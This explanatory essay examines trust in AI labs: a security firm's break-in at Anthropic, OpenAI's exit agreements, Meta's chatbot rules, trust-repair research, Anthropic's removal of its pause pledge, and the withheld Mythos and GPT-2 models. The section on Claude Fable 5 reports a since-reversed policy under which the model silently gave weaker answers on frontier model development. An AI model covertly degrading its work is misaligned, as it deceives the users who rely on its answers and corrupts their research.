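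Anthropic also said that Cathedral exaggerated the consequences for national security and broke the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done inside the systems. Cathedral said that it had kept its access to data to a minimum, in line with industry practice. According to Anthropic, the researchers spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software before turning to its suppliers' products. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* quotes Anthropic as saying that its monitoring "flagged some of Cathedral's activity before they reported it to us". Anthropic cut off the access the same day and said it had found no sign that anyone else had used the same weaknesses.

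Both companies had reasons to slant their accounts. Cathedral sells cybersecurity services and had recently signed contracts with three federal agencies, so an alarming result was good for its business. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. Alex Stamos, the head of information security at the AI startup Cognition, reviewed the findings and called them serious. He thought they showed a gap in how Anthropic deals with outside software suppliers and that the company could have done better. He also noted that the whole industry struggles with this problem.

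Anthropic also had some warning. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Пробили захист за 12 годин*, a developer who resigned publicly in September had criticised the company for discussing critical work on ordinary office tools such as Slack.

There is a fairly good case that Anthropic was careless, at least in how it dealt with its suppliers. It is harder to say what the break-in means for the weights. If Anthropic's account is right, its own software held out for days, which is mildly reassuring. But Cathedral says it deliberately limited what it looked at, so its researchers might have been able to reach the weights even though they didn't, and a spy would not have stopped where they did. An unnamed senior official in the Trump administration said that if a newly founded company could get this far, Chinese agencies would probably not find it very difficult. He was guessing too, extrapolating from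 business systems to whatever a foreign government might want.

As for honesty, "limited set" sounds more reassuring than "staff discussions of our most advanced models", but both descriptions can be true. The dispute over the programme's rules is about Cathedral's conduct, and an outsider would need a log of what Cathedral did and reported to settle it.

### Documents that conflicted with what a company said

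Two earlier cases at other labs are much better evidence about honesty, because the documents recorded decisions the companies had made.

In May 2024, Kelsey Piper of Vox reported on the agreements that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign. They had to promise never to criticise the company, and they could not acknowledge that the promise existed. Employees who refused to sign, or who broke the promise, risked losing equity they had already earned, which for many was worth a great deal of money.

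Sam Altman replied on X that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned equity and would not do so. He admitted that the exit papers had contained a provision about cancelling equity, and said he was embarrassed that he had not known about it and should have. Vox then published company documents that gave OpenAI similar powers over equity, some of them signed by Altman. OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity and released most of them from the promise not to criticise it.

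The signature makes Altman's claim of ignorance harder to believe, but it doesn't prove that he lied, because chief executives can sign long legal documents without reading them closely. The agreements were a problem for OpenAI's integrity whatever he knew, since people at the company drafted them and used them to pressure departing employees.

The agreements did not show that any particular statement about OpenAI's models was false. But former employees are among the few people who know how a lab makes decisions about safety and no longer depend on it for a salary, so outsiders might normally take their silence as a sign that nothing is badly wrong. Once outsiders knew that people who had left OpenAI might have to stay silent to keep their equity, that silence became much weaker evidence that nothing was wrong.

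The other case concerns Meta. On 14 August 2025, Reuters reported on an internal document of more than 200 pages that set out what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable behaviour by the company's chatbots. The rules allowed a chatbot to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with a child, and to produce false information if it acknowledged that the information was untrue. Reuters wrote that Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules.

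Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages about romantic conversations with children after Reuters asked about them. A spokesman, Andy Stone, said that the examples were erroneous and inconsistent with the company's policies, which prohibited sexualised content involving children.

That answer is hard to accept as it stands. Several departments had approved the document, and reviewers were supposed to apply it, which makes a bad example harder to explain as one employee's mistake. At the very least, Meta had two conflicting sets of rules on whether its chatbots could flirt with children, and the public had heard only about the stricter one. The document doesn't show how often the chatbots flirted with children, or whether senior executives knew what was in it.

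Both documents were leaked deliberately. People who leak deliberately usually choose damaging documents, so one bad document is weak evidence about the rest of a company's files. An accidental leak is closer to a random sample. Nobody picked out Anthropic's website drafts or its half a million lines of code to make it look bad, although journalists and developers then searched them for the most interesting parts. But if a company's approved rules contradict its public statements, the contradiction is real whatever the leaker's motive.

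Researchers can also find gaps between a lab's words and its conduct without a leak. George Washington University's *Researchers Find Major Gaps Between AI Company Rhetoric and Responsible AI Reality* (2025) describes a study by Michael Moreno and Susan Ariel Aaronson of chatbots from OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and xAI. They examined the companies' websites and technical documents, questioned the chatbots, and concluded that the companies' conduct differed strikingly from their language about responsible AI. Such a study can find broken promises that are visible in a released product, but it could not have found OpenAI's exit agreements.

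### How people react to failures of competence and of integrity

People don't revise their opinions with a calculator, and psychologists have studied what they do when someone they trusted seems to have let them down. Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004), in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, ran two experiments on whether an apology or a denial restores more trust. (This Kim is not the developer who analysed the Claude Code leak.)

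In a pilot study, 71 students watched a video of a job interview in which the recruiter mentioned an unproven accusation that the candidate, an accountant, had filed an incorrect tax return in her last job. Some students heard that she had not known the tax rules well enough, and others heard that she had done it on purpose. The accusation of ignorance lowered her average competence rating from 5.64 to 2.68 on a scale from 1 to 7. It also lowered her integrity rating from 5.32 to 3.51, although these students had heard no accusation of dishonesty. The researchers suspected that this was partly because they had stopped the video right after the accusation, which left viewers wondering what else might come out. News of a leak is often incomplete in the same way.

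In the first main experiment, 200 students saw the accountant respond on video. She either took responsibility, apologised and said it would not happen again, or she denied the accusation and blamed office politics. In the second experiment, 444 students saw the same videos and then read an official ruling that found her guilty or cleared her. The table gives the average ratings of her integrity.

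| Accusation | Her response | No ruling | Found guilty | Cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did not know the rules | Apology | 5.32 | 4.60 | 5.34 |
| Did not know the rules | Denial | 4.27 | 2.62 | 5.07 |
| Broke them on purpose | Apology | 2.73 | 2.63 | 3.39 |
| Broke them on purpose | Denial | 4.39 | 2.72 | 5.30 |

Without a ruling, an apology worked better than a denial after a failure of competence, and a denial worked better after a failure of integrity. When the accountant denied an honest mistake and the ruling then went against her, students rated her integrity as low as if she had cheated on purpose. If she had cheated, students rated her integrity almost the same whether she had confessed or lied, but they were less willing to hire her if she had lied.

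Kim and colleagues explain the pattern by how people interpret single acts. Even a very able person sometimes performs badly, so one failure doesn't prove incompetence, and an apology suggests that the next attempt will go better. But people assume that an honest person would never cheat, so they take an apology for cheating as proof of dishonesty. Later good behaviour does little to restore their trust, since dishonest people also behave well when someone is watching.

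Judging by these results, Anthropic chose well when it quickly called the March leaks human error. A denial would have done serious damage, because thousands of developers already had the code. But the experiments also show why outsiders should be careful with such explanations. The accountant's alleged act, an incorrect tax return, was the same in every version, and only the account of her motive differed. A company under suspicion therefore has good reason to present a failure as a mistake. Altman said he had not known about the equity provision, and Meta called its rules erroneous. Both answers presented the problem as one of competence rather than honesty. Either may be true, but a company would say much the same if it were false, so outsiders need other evidence, such as drafts, dates or the names of those who approved a document.

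The participants were business students judging one fictional accountant, whereas a lab may have millions of users. Companies can also respond in ways that the accountant could not, such as dismissing people or inviting outside oversight. Later work suggests that part of the pattern carries over to organisations. Rhodes, Clarke and Yamaguchi summarise research in which organisations lost more trust through failures of integrity than through failures of competence, and regained less of it by apologising. Fuoli et al. tested a company's responses and found that denial worked better than apology. They also say that experiments on trust between individuals have consistently found that people accused of deliberate abuse can lose more trust by apologising than by denying it. The public may therefore punish a truthful confession more than a lie that nobody exposes.

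Trust also seems to fall more easily than it rises. *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* (Slovic, 1993) describes a study in which 103 college students read 45 imaginary news items about a nuclear power plant in their community and rated how much each would change their trust in its managers. Bad news had much larger effects than good news. The only item that raised trust a great deal was the creation of a board of local citizens and environmentalists with legal authority to shut the plant down. Slovic pointed out that people notice accidents and lies because they are definite events, while safe operation is mostly days on which nothing happens. Similarly, the press doesn't report it when Anthropic packages a version of Claude Code correctly.

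Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, surveyed 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food and also found that negative events affected trust more than positive ones. *New Information and Social Trust* (2002) reports two surveys, on nuclear power and the food supply, in which both the kind of news and people's initial trust in the industry made a difference. If this holds for AI, the same leak will reduce trust more among people who already distrusted the labs, and Anthropic's admirers may hardly react. These studies measure how people say they would respond to news, which may differ from how they respond to real news.

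Recent experiments with AI mostly test trust in a machine. In *Evaluation of Failure Communication Strategies for Trust Repair in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), people built LEGO cars with instructions from an AI assistant, and they trusted it more if it admitted its mistakes than if it did nothing to repair trust. *When Robots Say No* (2025) reviews similar work with robots. An apology could help when people blamed a robot's lack of competence, but in one set of experiments no strategy fully restored trust in a robot's integrity. In another, the most effective explanation blamed outside circumstances. These results resemble those for the accountant, but people who forgive a chatbot for a wrong instruction may not forgive the company that made it.

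Surveys measure trust in the companies, but they can't isolate the effect of a leak as an experiment could. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, asked 1,999 American users of AI assistants in June 2026 how trustworthy they found the providers. By then, they could have heard about the March leaks, the end of the pause pledge and much else. Survey measures can also hide the difference between trust in a company's competence and trust in its integrity. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) uses a single score for trust in AI companies, which averages answers to three questions: a general one, one on whether developers put safety over profits, and one on whether they can control their AI. Someone who thinks the companies are sincere but unable to control their AI can get the same score as someone who thinks they are skilled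 but put profits over safety.

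## Why did changes to Anthropic's safety rules anger people who followed them closely?

Two of Anthropic's announcements in 2026 angered people who read its safety documents closely. In February the company removed the pause pledge from its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). In June it disclosed, deep in a long system card, that a new model would give some AI developers weaker answers without telling them. The critics objected to Anthropic's deliberate choices, and neither announcement followed a leak or a break-in.

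### The promise of 2023

In version 1.0 of the RSP, Anthropic (2023) sorted AI models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the levels that the US government uses for dangerous biological materials. Anthropic placed its models of the time at ASL-2 because they showed early signs of dangerous capabilities but were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. An ASL-3 model would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon, or would show a limited ability to operate on its own. Each higher level required stricter protection of the model weights and precautions before release. Anthropic did not define ASL-4 but promised to do so before training an ASL-3 model.

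Anthropic pledged to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could build more capable models faster than it could meet the safety requirements for them. It expected the ASL-3 requirements to be "difficult, binding constraints" that might matter within a year or two.

Anthropic also said in a footnote that it would not count other companies' language models as part of the baseline when judging how much danger a model added. Otherwise each company could point to a rival's dangerous model to excuse its own, and standards would fall everywhere.

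Anthropic advertised its commitment to pause. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a response to the British government's proposals, it called the commitment "perhaps the most notable aspect of the RSP" and said it was adopting the policy unilaterally. As late as May 2025, in version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), it described the RSP as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

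Anthropic always had ways out of its pledge, though. In version 1.0 it announced that it would update the policy as it learned more. It also kept an escape clause, whose history Williams and Freund trace in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the AI governance research organisation GovAI. At first, the clause let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. From version 2.0, in October 2024, Anthropic could loosen them if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent precautions. Anthropic put this much broader condition in a footnote. According to Williams and Freund, many people seem to have kept believing that the pledge was binding, and Anthropic didn't correct them.

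### What replaced the pledge

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promises to keep its ASL-3 protections or better ones. Stronger measures, such as security that could stop well-resourced attackers from stealing model weights, are now among its recommendations for the industry. Anthropic wrote that it would argue for these but "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

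Anthropic replaced the pledge with new planning and reporting duties. It must publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy, and grade its own progress. It calls these "public goals" rather than hard commitments. Every three to six months, it must also publish a Risk Report on how dangerous its models are, including some it uses only internally, and explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. The chief executive and a designated safety officer approve each report. If their case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway, they also need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern the company. Version 1.0 had excluded rivals' models from the calculation.

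Anthropic must submit a Risk Report to outside reviewers only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version omits so much that a reader could not meaningfully judge its conclusions. Anthropic defined a highly capable model as one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. The reviewers see a nearly complete version, cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and can publish their criticism.

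The promise to delay survives in a narrower form, which depends on what competitors do.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | Match or exceed their precautions overall, and delay until it does |
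| A competitor has a much better precaution that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

None of these commitments requires Anthropic to delay when a careless competitor is level with it or close behind. A commercial company would be most tempted to cut corners in that situation, and Anthropic chose not to cover it. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Holden Karnofsky, the Anthropic employee who led the rewrite, judged both the upsides and the downsides of the list of commitments to be "pretty low", because a company can rarely know how well its competitors protect their models.

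Anthropic has revised the policy several times since. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* page lists the changes, and the latest version appears to be 3.4, effective 8 July 2026. Version 3.1, in April, made clear that Anthropic may pause even when no commitment requires it, and the current text adds that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases. Any company is free to pause, so these statements describe Anthropic's intentions without binding it. Version 3.2 matters more because it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an outside review and approve the reviewers, so the decision no longer rests with management alone.

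In version 3.4 Anthropic also narrowed the threshold for AI that automates research. Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed if AI tools greatly sped up the work but something else, such as a chip shortage, slowed it enough to keep overall progress level. It argued that the threshold should mark the start of runaway acceleration, which a steady pace would not show. But version 3.0 used much the same test to decide when outside review becomes compulsory, so a narrower test could postpone the review. Anthropic also reduced the number of employees entitled to see a completely unredacted Risk Report from all staff with ordinary clearance to at least 200 people, citing its growth and the sensitivity of some information.

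### Anthropic's case for the change

Anthropic mainly argues that the danger to the world depends on every developer. If one company stopped to improve its precautions while the others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic said this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for.

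Every lab can make this argument, and if they all believe it, none of them will stop. Karnofsky replies that not all of Anthropic's competitors would prefer to slow down. He thinks some companies not far behind would treat a pause as a chance to overtake. In the current political climate, he adds, a lone pause would make Anthropic look "deluded and over-alarmist" and help its rivals recruit staff and raise money. The disagreement is therefore partly about how competitors would behave, which nobody has tested, and partly about whether Anthropic is more careful than they are. Karnofsky accepts that a lone pause might be right in some future circumstances, but he doesn't think anyone can define them well enough in advance to make a promise.

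Anthropic also found its thresholds hard to measure. Its announcement gave biology as an example (Anthropic, 2026). The company's models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer make a strong case that the risk is low. But passing doesn't show that a novice with a chatbot could make a weapon. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were still ambiguous. By the time such a trial ends, more powerful models are available. Anthropic turned on its ASL-3 protections as a precaution in May 2025, and more than nine months later Karnofsky wrote that the company still lacked compelling evidence of high risk. The original plan had assumed that crossing a threshold would produce evidence strong enough to persuade governments and other companies to act.

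The higher ASLs might have been impossible to reach without help. Anthropic cites a report by RAND, a research institute, which describes the security needed to stop the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined these levels loosely enough to meet them easily, but said this would have defeated the purpose of the policy.

Karnofsky acknowledges that the pledge gave Anthropic's staff a strong reason not to declare a threshold crossed, because doing so might force the company to pause. He describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant capabilities or that the precautions were on track. He does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result. Still, this pressure is a serious argument for the rewrite, because a rule that encourages a company to underestimate danger can be worse than a weaker rule. It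 also gives outsiders a reason to re-examine the reassuring judgments Anthropic published while the old rule was in force.

According to Karnofsky, Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to people seeking help with chemical and biological weapons without the old RSP or something like it. Blocking such requests took work from many departments, and the policy gave them a common goal. He thinks an ambitious but achievable public goal can do the same without the threat of a pause, since missing it would embarrass managers and count in performance reviews, but he calls this an open question. By April 2026, Anthropic had reported in its log of policy changes that it had met two of its first roadmap goals, which were to launch some ambitious security research projects and to complete an internal report (Anthropic, 2026). Both were useful steps, but neither tested whether the company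 would meet a goal that delayed a profitable release.

### The case against it

Critics of the change can quote Anthropic itself, which told a government that its pledge to stop was the most notable part of its policy and described the requirements as binding. Such a promise is useful to outsiders mainly because it should still hold when stopping is expensive. If the company can remove it shortly before that point, people who credited Anthropic for it in 2023 did so too early.

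The timing supports this complaint. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic wrote that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross the lower of two thresholds for automating AI research. But it admitted that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgments than it would like. Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to argue in detail that it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing their own goals. Version 3.0 then replaced both thresholds with one at the higher level. Anthropic did not stop examining the problem, since it had already promised to write reports on the risk of sabotage by its more advanced models.

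However, Karnofsky says he began pushing for the change in February 2025, a year before it happened, which suggests the retreat wasn't sudden. He says Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the higher thresholds within two years, and that meeting the requirements in that time would have meant a pause, possibly for years. So the critics are right that the company dropped the pledge when keeping it might soon have required a pause. Karnofsky agrees with that but denies that pausing would have made anyone safer.

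Williams and Freund began with a rather negative view and became more positive after studying the policy. They worried most that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking the old pledge would have brought public scrutiny and possibly intervention by regulators, and they doubted that a Risk Report in which Anthropic admits to high risk and carries on would have the same effect. Other companies might also weaken their own promises without adding new reporting. But Williams and Freund had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, so they preferred an open admission to a promise that the company would abandon or explain away when the time came. They also valued the new information about internal models.

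Williams and Freund still thought that Anthropic could have promised more. It could have guaranteed a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, or required the board to approve the release of any model above a certain level of capability. Either would have burdened the company much less than a pause. Anthropic instead sets its own goals, judges whether it has met them and decides what to leave out. Williams and Freund also argued that a company that believes only collective action can solve the problem should press harder for regulation. A commenter on Karnofsky's essay made the same point more angrily. He had expected Anthropic to weaken its commitments, and was more saddened that, in his view, it was evading responsibility for bringing about regulation.

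METR has a particular interest in the policy because it helped to develop the idea of RSPs in 2023, when it was called ARC Evals. Chris Painter, its policy director, read an early draft of version 3.0 and told TIME magazine that Anthropic seemed to be moving into "triage mode" because methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with the models. He took this as a sign that society was unprepared. He also worried that without clear thresholds, the danger could rise gradually without ever setting off an alarm. This objection to the new design is stronger than a complaint about bad faith because it would apply even if everyone at Anthropic were sincere. Karnofsky would reply that the old thresholds didn't work either, since nobody could tell when a model had crossed them.

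### A broken promise or a permitted revision?

There is no public evidence that Anthropic broke the pledge while it was in force, which would have meant training or releasing a model that needed precautions the company did not have. In October 2024, it admitted smaller failures. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities.

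It is less clear whether Anthropic was entitled to withdraw the pledge. In version 1.0, it described updates as defining higher levels and making "course corrections to existing levels and safety measures". That wording clearly allowed it to change the details of ASL-3 security, but is harder to read as permission to remove the pause, which gave the levels their force. The 2024 escape clause is a better defence because it covered careless competitors, the problem the company now describes.

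But using the escape clause might have been more awkward than rewriting the policy. Karnofsky quotes METR's original proposal, which advised a company in this position to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe. Anthropic rewrote the policy before it reached the higher levels, so it never had to tell them this. Karnofsky considered keeping the old policy until Anthropic needed the clause. He decided that using it would probably alarm nobody, and that other companies would learn they could scrap a commitment as soon as it became inconvenient, though they could easily learn the same thing from an early rewrite.

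Anthropic had therefore reserved the right to make the change, at least in broad terms, but the change also broke an expectation that Anthropic had encouraged. Karnofsky comes close to accepting this when he writes that it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic would bind itself to pause alone, "and Anthropic is responsible for that." He also complains that people treat any loosening of a safety policy as dishonourable, whatever its merits. That complaint seems unfair to the people who relied on the pledge, because someone can agree that the new policy is wiser and still conclude that Anthropic's next promise deserves less weight than its first.

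### OpenAI's changes of policy and mission

OpenAI also made its safety rules depend more on its competitors. The first version of its Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, allowed it to release only models whose risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower, and required it to stop developing any model whose risk remained "critical". The April 2025 version added that OpenAI might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and to keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

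OpenAI's exception resembles the escape clause that Anthropic had adopted six months earlier. OpenAI kept the rule itself, whereas Anthropic later removed its rule. OpenAI must announce any adjustment, and outsiders can check whether it keeps that commitment. But OpenAI decides for itself whether a competitor's safeguards are comparable, just as Anthropic decides whether it has a significant lead.

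OpenAI has also changed the wording of its mission. In its US tax return for 2023, the non-profit that controls OpenAI said its mission was to build AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In its return for 2024, it dropped the word "safely" and the passage about money, and said its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity".

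The change looks less serious beside OpenAI's earlier documents. The shorter wording comes almost unchanged from the charter OpenAI published in 2018, so the company didn't invent it to drop a promise about safety. In that charter, OpenAI also promised that if a careful, like-minded project came close to building artificial general intelligence first, it would stop competing with that project and help it. The loss of the passage about money is more significant, because in October 2025 OpenAI completed a restructuring that made it easier for investors to profit. But a mission statement doesn't require any particular test or safeguard, so dropping a word from one is weaker evidence about a company's conduct than changing the conditions under which it will release a model.

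### The hidden limit in Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the first publicly available model from a class that it had previously considered too dangerous for general release. Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5, which only selected partners can use, but has extra safeguards. When a user asks for something risky in biology or cybersecurity, Fable 5 visibly redirects the request to Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model.

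Anthropic treated requests about "frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most advanced language models, differently from others. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), quotes the original passage from the 319-page system card, which Anthropic has since replaced. According to that passage, the company had limited Fable 5's effectiveness on such work, including systems for the first stage of training, systems that spread training across many computers, and the design of specialised chips. The limits would "not be visible to the user", who would still get an answer, but a worse one.

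Anthropic said it could change the user's prompt before the model processed it, alter the model's internal calculations to steer its behaviour, or modify the model with a small amount of extra training. It expected these methods to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, from fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations.

The practice was therefore only partly secret. Anthropic published the general rule in its system card, where critics found it within hours, but would not disclose whether it had weakened a particular answer. Publishing the rule was more honest than keeping the limit wholly secret. But customers who didn't read the system card would not have known about the rule, and even those who did couldn't have told which answers to trust.

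Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that the critics included safety experts who usually side with Anthropic. Some objected mainly because the limits were hidden. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called it "shockingly hostile" to weaken the model's machine-learning work without telling the user, according to Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work*. Customers also worried that they had paid for work the model had deliberately done badly. Willison disliked the idea of a model silently corrupting its replies to slow down research that might conflict with Anthropic's goals.

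This objection is strong even if Anthropic's estimate of 0.03 per cent was right. All models sometimes give poor answers, so once a company says it makes some answers worse on purpose and won't say which, every AI researcher with a disappointing result has a reason to suspect sabotage. In March, a Hacker News user had feared something similar after seeing the fake tools in Claude Code's leaked source. The code did not support that fear, but in June Anthropic announced a measure quite close to what the user had described.

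Other critics worried more about who would be allowed to do AI research. Nathan Lambert, who works on openly available models, wrote that the policy made Anthropic look "anti-science". Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic employee, argued that it would slow work on diseases such as cancer that depended on advances in AI. Anthropic said its limits targeted only the development of the most advanced language models and should not affect the vast majority of research. The silent version made it almost impossible for users to check whether Anthropic's filters were that accurate.

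Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic would go on using its best model for its own research while hindering everyone else's. He argued that AI would keep advancing and Anthropic would gain power over its competitors. Ball feared wider damage, writing that the policy greatly strengthened the argument that AI safety was "hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs".

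### Is there a case for a safeguard that users can't see?

Anthropic said it limited this work because Fable 5 could speed up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models. The company argued that a technical limit would also restrain "the actors most willing to violate these terms".

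That is a reason to have a limit, but hiding it needs a separate reason. The best one is that people who see which requests are refused can get round the safeguard by changing the wording until one gets through. With a silent limit, they may waste weeks on bad advice. Banks have a similar reason not to explain every fraud check to customers whose payments they stop. After the reversal, Anthropic also warned that users might see more false alarms while it improved its filters, which suggests that openness has a practical drawback.

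The comparison with banks has a weakness. A bank that suspects fraud openly blocks the payment, so honest customers can complain. A researcher wrongly flagged by Anthropic's filter would have received a plausible but inferior answer without being told, and might have built on it. Anthropic could have refused openly and still kept the details of its filter secret.

Anthropic's choice of which safeguard to hide also undermines the argument for secrecy. If secrecy makes a safeguard much more effective, the case for it should be strongest where one successful request could help someone make a weapon. Yet Anthropic used visible safeguards for biology and cybersecurity and hid only the limit on work that might help its competitors. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) refers to the measures as "competitive use safeguards" in a section heading. The phrase may refer only to the ban in the terms of service,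 but it also fits the suspicion that Anthropic's motive was partly commercial. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, accepted that people could see the limit as more a competitive move than a safety measure. He thought Anthropic would still have a legitimate reason not to help rivals build advanced models, and that its serious mistake was hiding the limit.

Anthropic backed down quickly. On 10 June a spokesperson told Goldman, "We made the wrong tradeoff, and we apologize for not getting the balance right." Anthropic would now send flagged requests visibly to Opus 4.8, as it did with requests on the other restricted subjects. By 11 June it had revised the system card and recorded the change in a list of corrections at the front. The list mentions the earlier safeguard, but the original description is gone from the relevant section, so readers need a copy such as Willison's to see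 exactly what Anthropic first announced.

The reversal addressed the complaint about concealment, since users can now see when Anthropic has restricted them and can take their work elsewhere. It did not address Howard's complaint, because Anthropic still limits other developers' use of the model for this research while remaining free to use it for its own research. Anthropic can defend that arrangement only by claiming to be a safer developer than the companies it restricts, and after February its critics were less willing to believe that claim.

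## Why are warnings about a dangerous model taken for advertising?

Claude Fable 5 belonged to a class of models that Anthropic had declined to release in April 2026, saying they were too good at attacking software. Many people took that warning for advertising. Some compared it to 2019, when OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 and then held most of it back.

### OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2

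In *Better language models and their implications* (14 February 2019), OpenAI described GPT-2, a model that could continue almost any text with coherent paragraphs. OpenAI feared that people would use it to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and mass-produce spam and abusive posts. It therefore published a technical paper and a much smaller version of the model, but withheld the full model, the training data and the training code.

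When OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 model, its wording was more cautious than people now make it sound. It called the decision an experiment and wrote that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It expected that other researchers could reproduce the model, and hoped to give the field some time to discuss the consequences first. But in the same announcement, OpenAI boasted of record test scores and invited readers who were excited by such work to apply for a job.

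Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, wrote the day after OpenAI announced GPT-2 that academics who worked on language had reacted mostly negatively. Some said the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was holding it back to attract the media. Packt Hub collected similar comments from Twitter. Mark Riedl, an AI researcher, called the decision a "win-win-win" for OpenAI. He wrote that the work was good, but that withholding it made it look even better, stopped others from replicating it, and let OpenAI talk about saving the world. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* took OpenAI's side, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to make and that researchers had to consider how people might misuse their models.

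Riedl's point about replication applies to any warning that a model is dangerous. The model itself is the best evidence, so when a company withholds it, outsiders lack the means to check the warning.

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages. The first public version was only 8 per cent the size of the full model, according to MIT Technology Review. OpenAI published larger versions in May and August while outside partners studied the full model. It released the full model on 5 November, Synced (2019) reported. By then, other developers had published larger language models.

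OpenAI cited findings from its partners when it explained the final release of GPT-2. In a survey by Cornell University, people gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 for the version already available. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extra training could make GPT-2 produce extremist propaganda. But OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", though it admitted that it could not know about every threat.

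OpenAI seems to have overestimated the danger of GPT-2, but its warning may have been sincere. People now cite the episode for opposite purposes. In *Claude Mythos*, Mowshowitz called GPT-2 harmless in hindsight but thought the concern had been reasonable, because OpenAI did not know what it had made. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, argued in *The revenge of Claude Mythos* that the episode started a routine he summarised as "Scare, hype, release." He pointed out that Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, who all went on to Anthropic, had helped write the 2019 announcement.

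### The warning about Claude Mythos

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, announced Claude Mythos Preview, the model whose draft launch post had leaked two weeks earlier. Anthropic said AI could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities", which are flaws that an attacker could use. According to the company, the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

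Anthropic restricted the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. These organisations would use it to find and fix flaws in their own systems before attackers had a similar tool. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model and donated $4 million to groups that work on open-source security.

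Anthropic said in the system card for Mythos that it was not withholding the model because of the RSP, and it judged that the catastrophic risks the policy covers remained low. So Anthropic held the model back when none of its own rules required it to, which is a point in its favour. But outsiders also had no published rule for when the restriction should end. They had only Anthropic's statement that it eventually wanted users to have models of this class, once it could detect and block the most dangerous outputs.

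The warning became more alarming as it spread. The headline of Small (2026), *Anthropic Warns Its New AI Could Enable ‘Weapons We Can’t Even Envision.’*, attributes the weapons remark to Anthropic, but the article attributes it to Roman Yampolskiy, an AI researcher. Anthropic had written nearly the opposite in its system card. It believed, though with great uncertainty, that the catastrophic risk from new kinds of chemical and biological weapons would stay low even if it released Mythos to everyone. Readers who dismissed the headline as hype were right, but Anthropic had not made the claim in it.

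On 2 June, in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations to the project, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. A week later it released Fable 5 with filters for risky requests. Dianne Na Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, said the company was "feeling more confident with our safety guardrails" (Nolan, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, 2026). Fable 5 cost twice as much as Claude Opus 4.8, the next most capable model.

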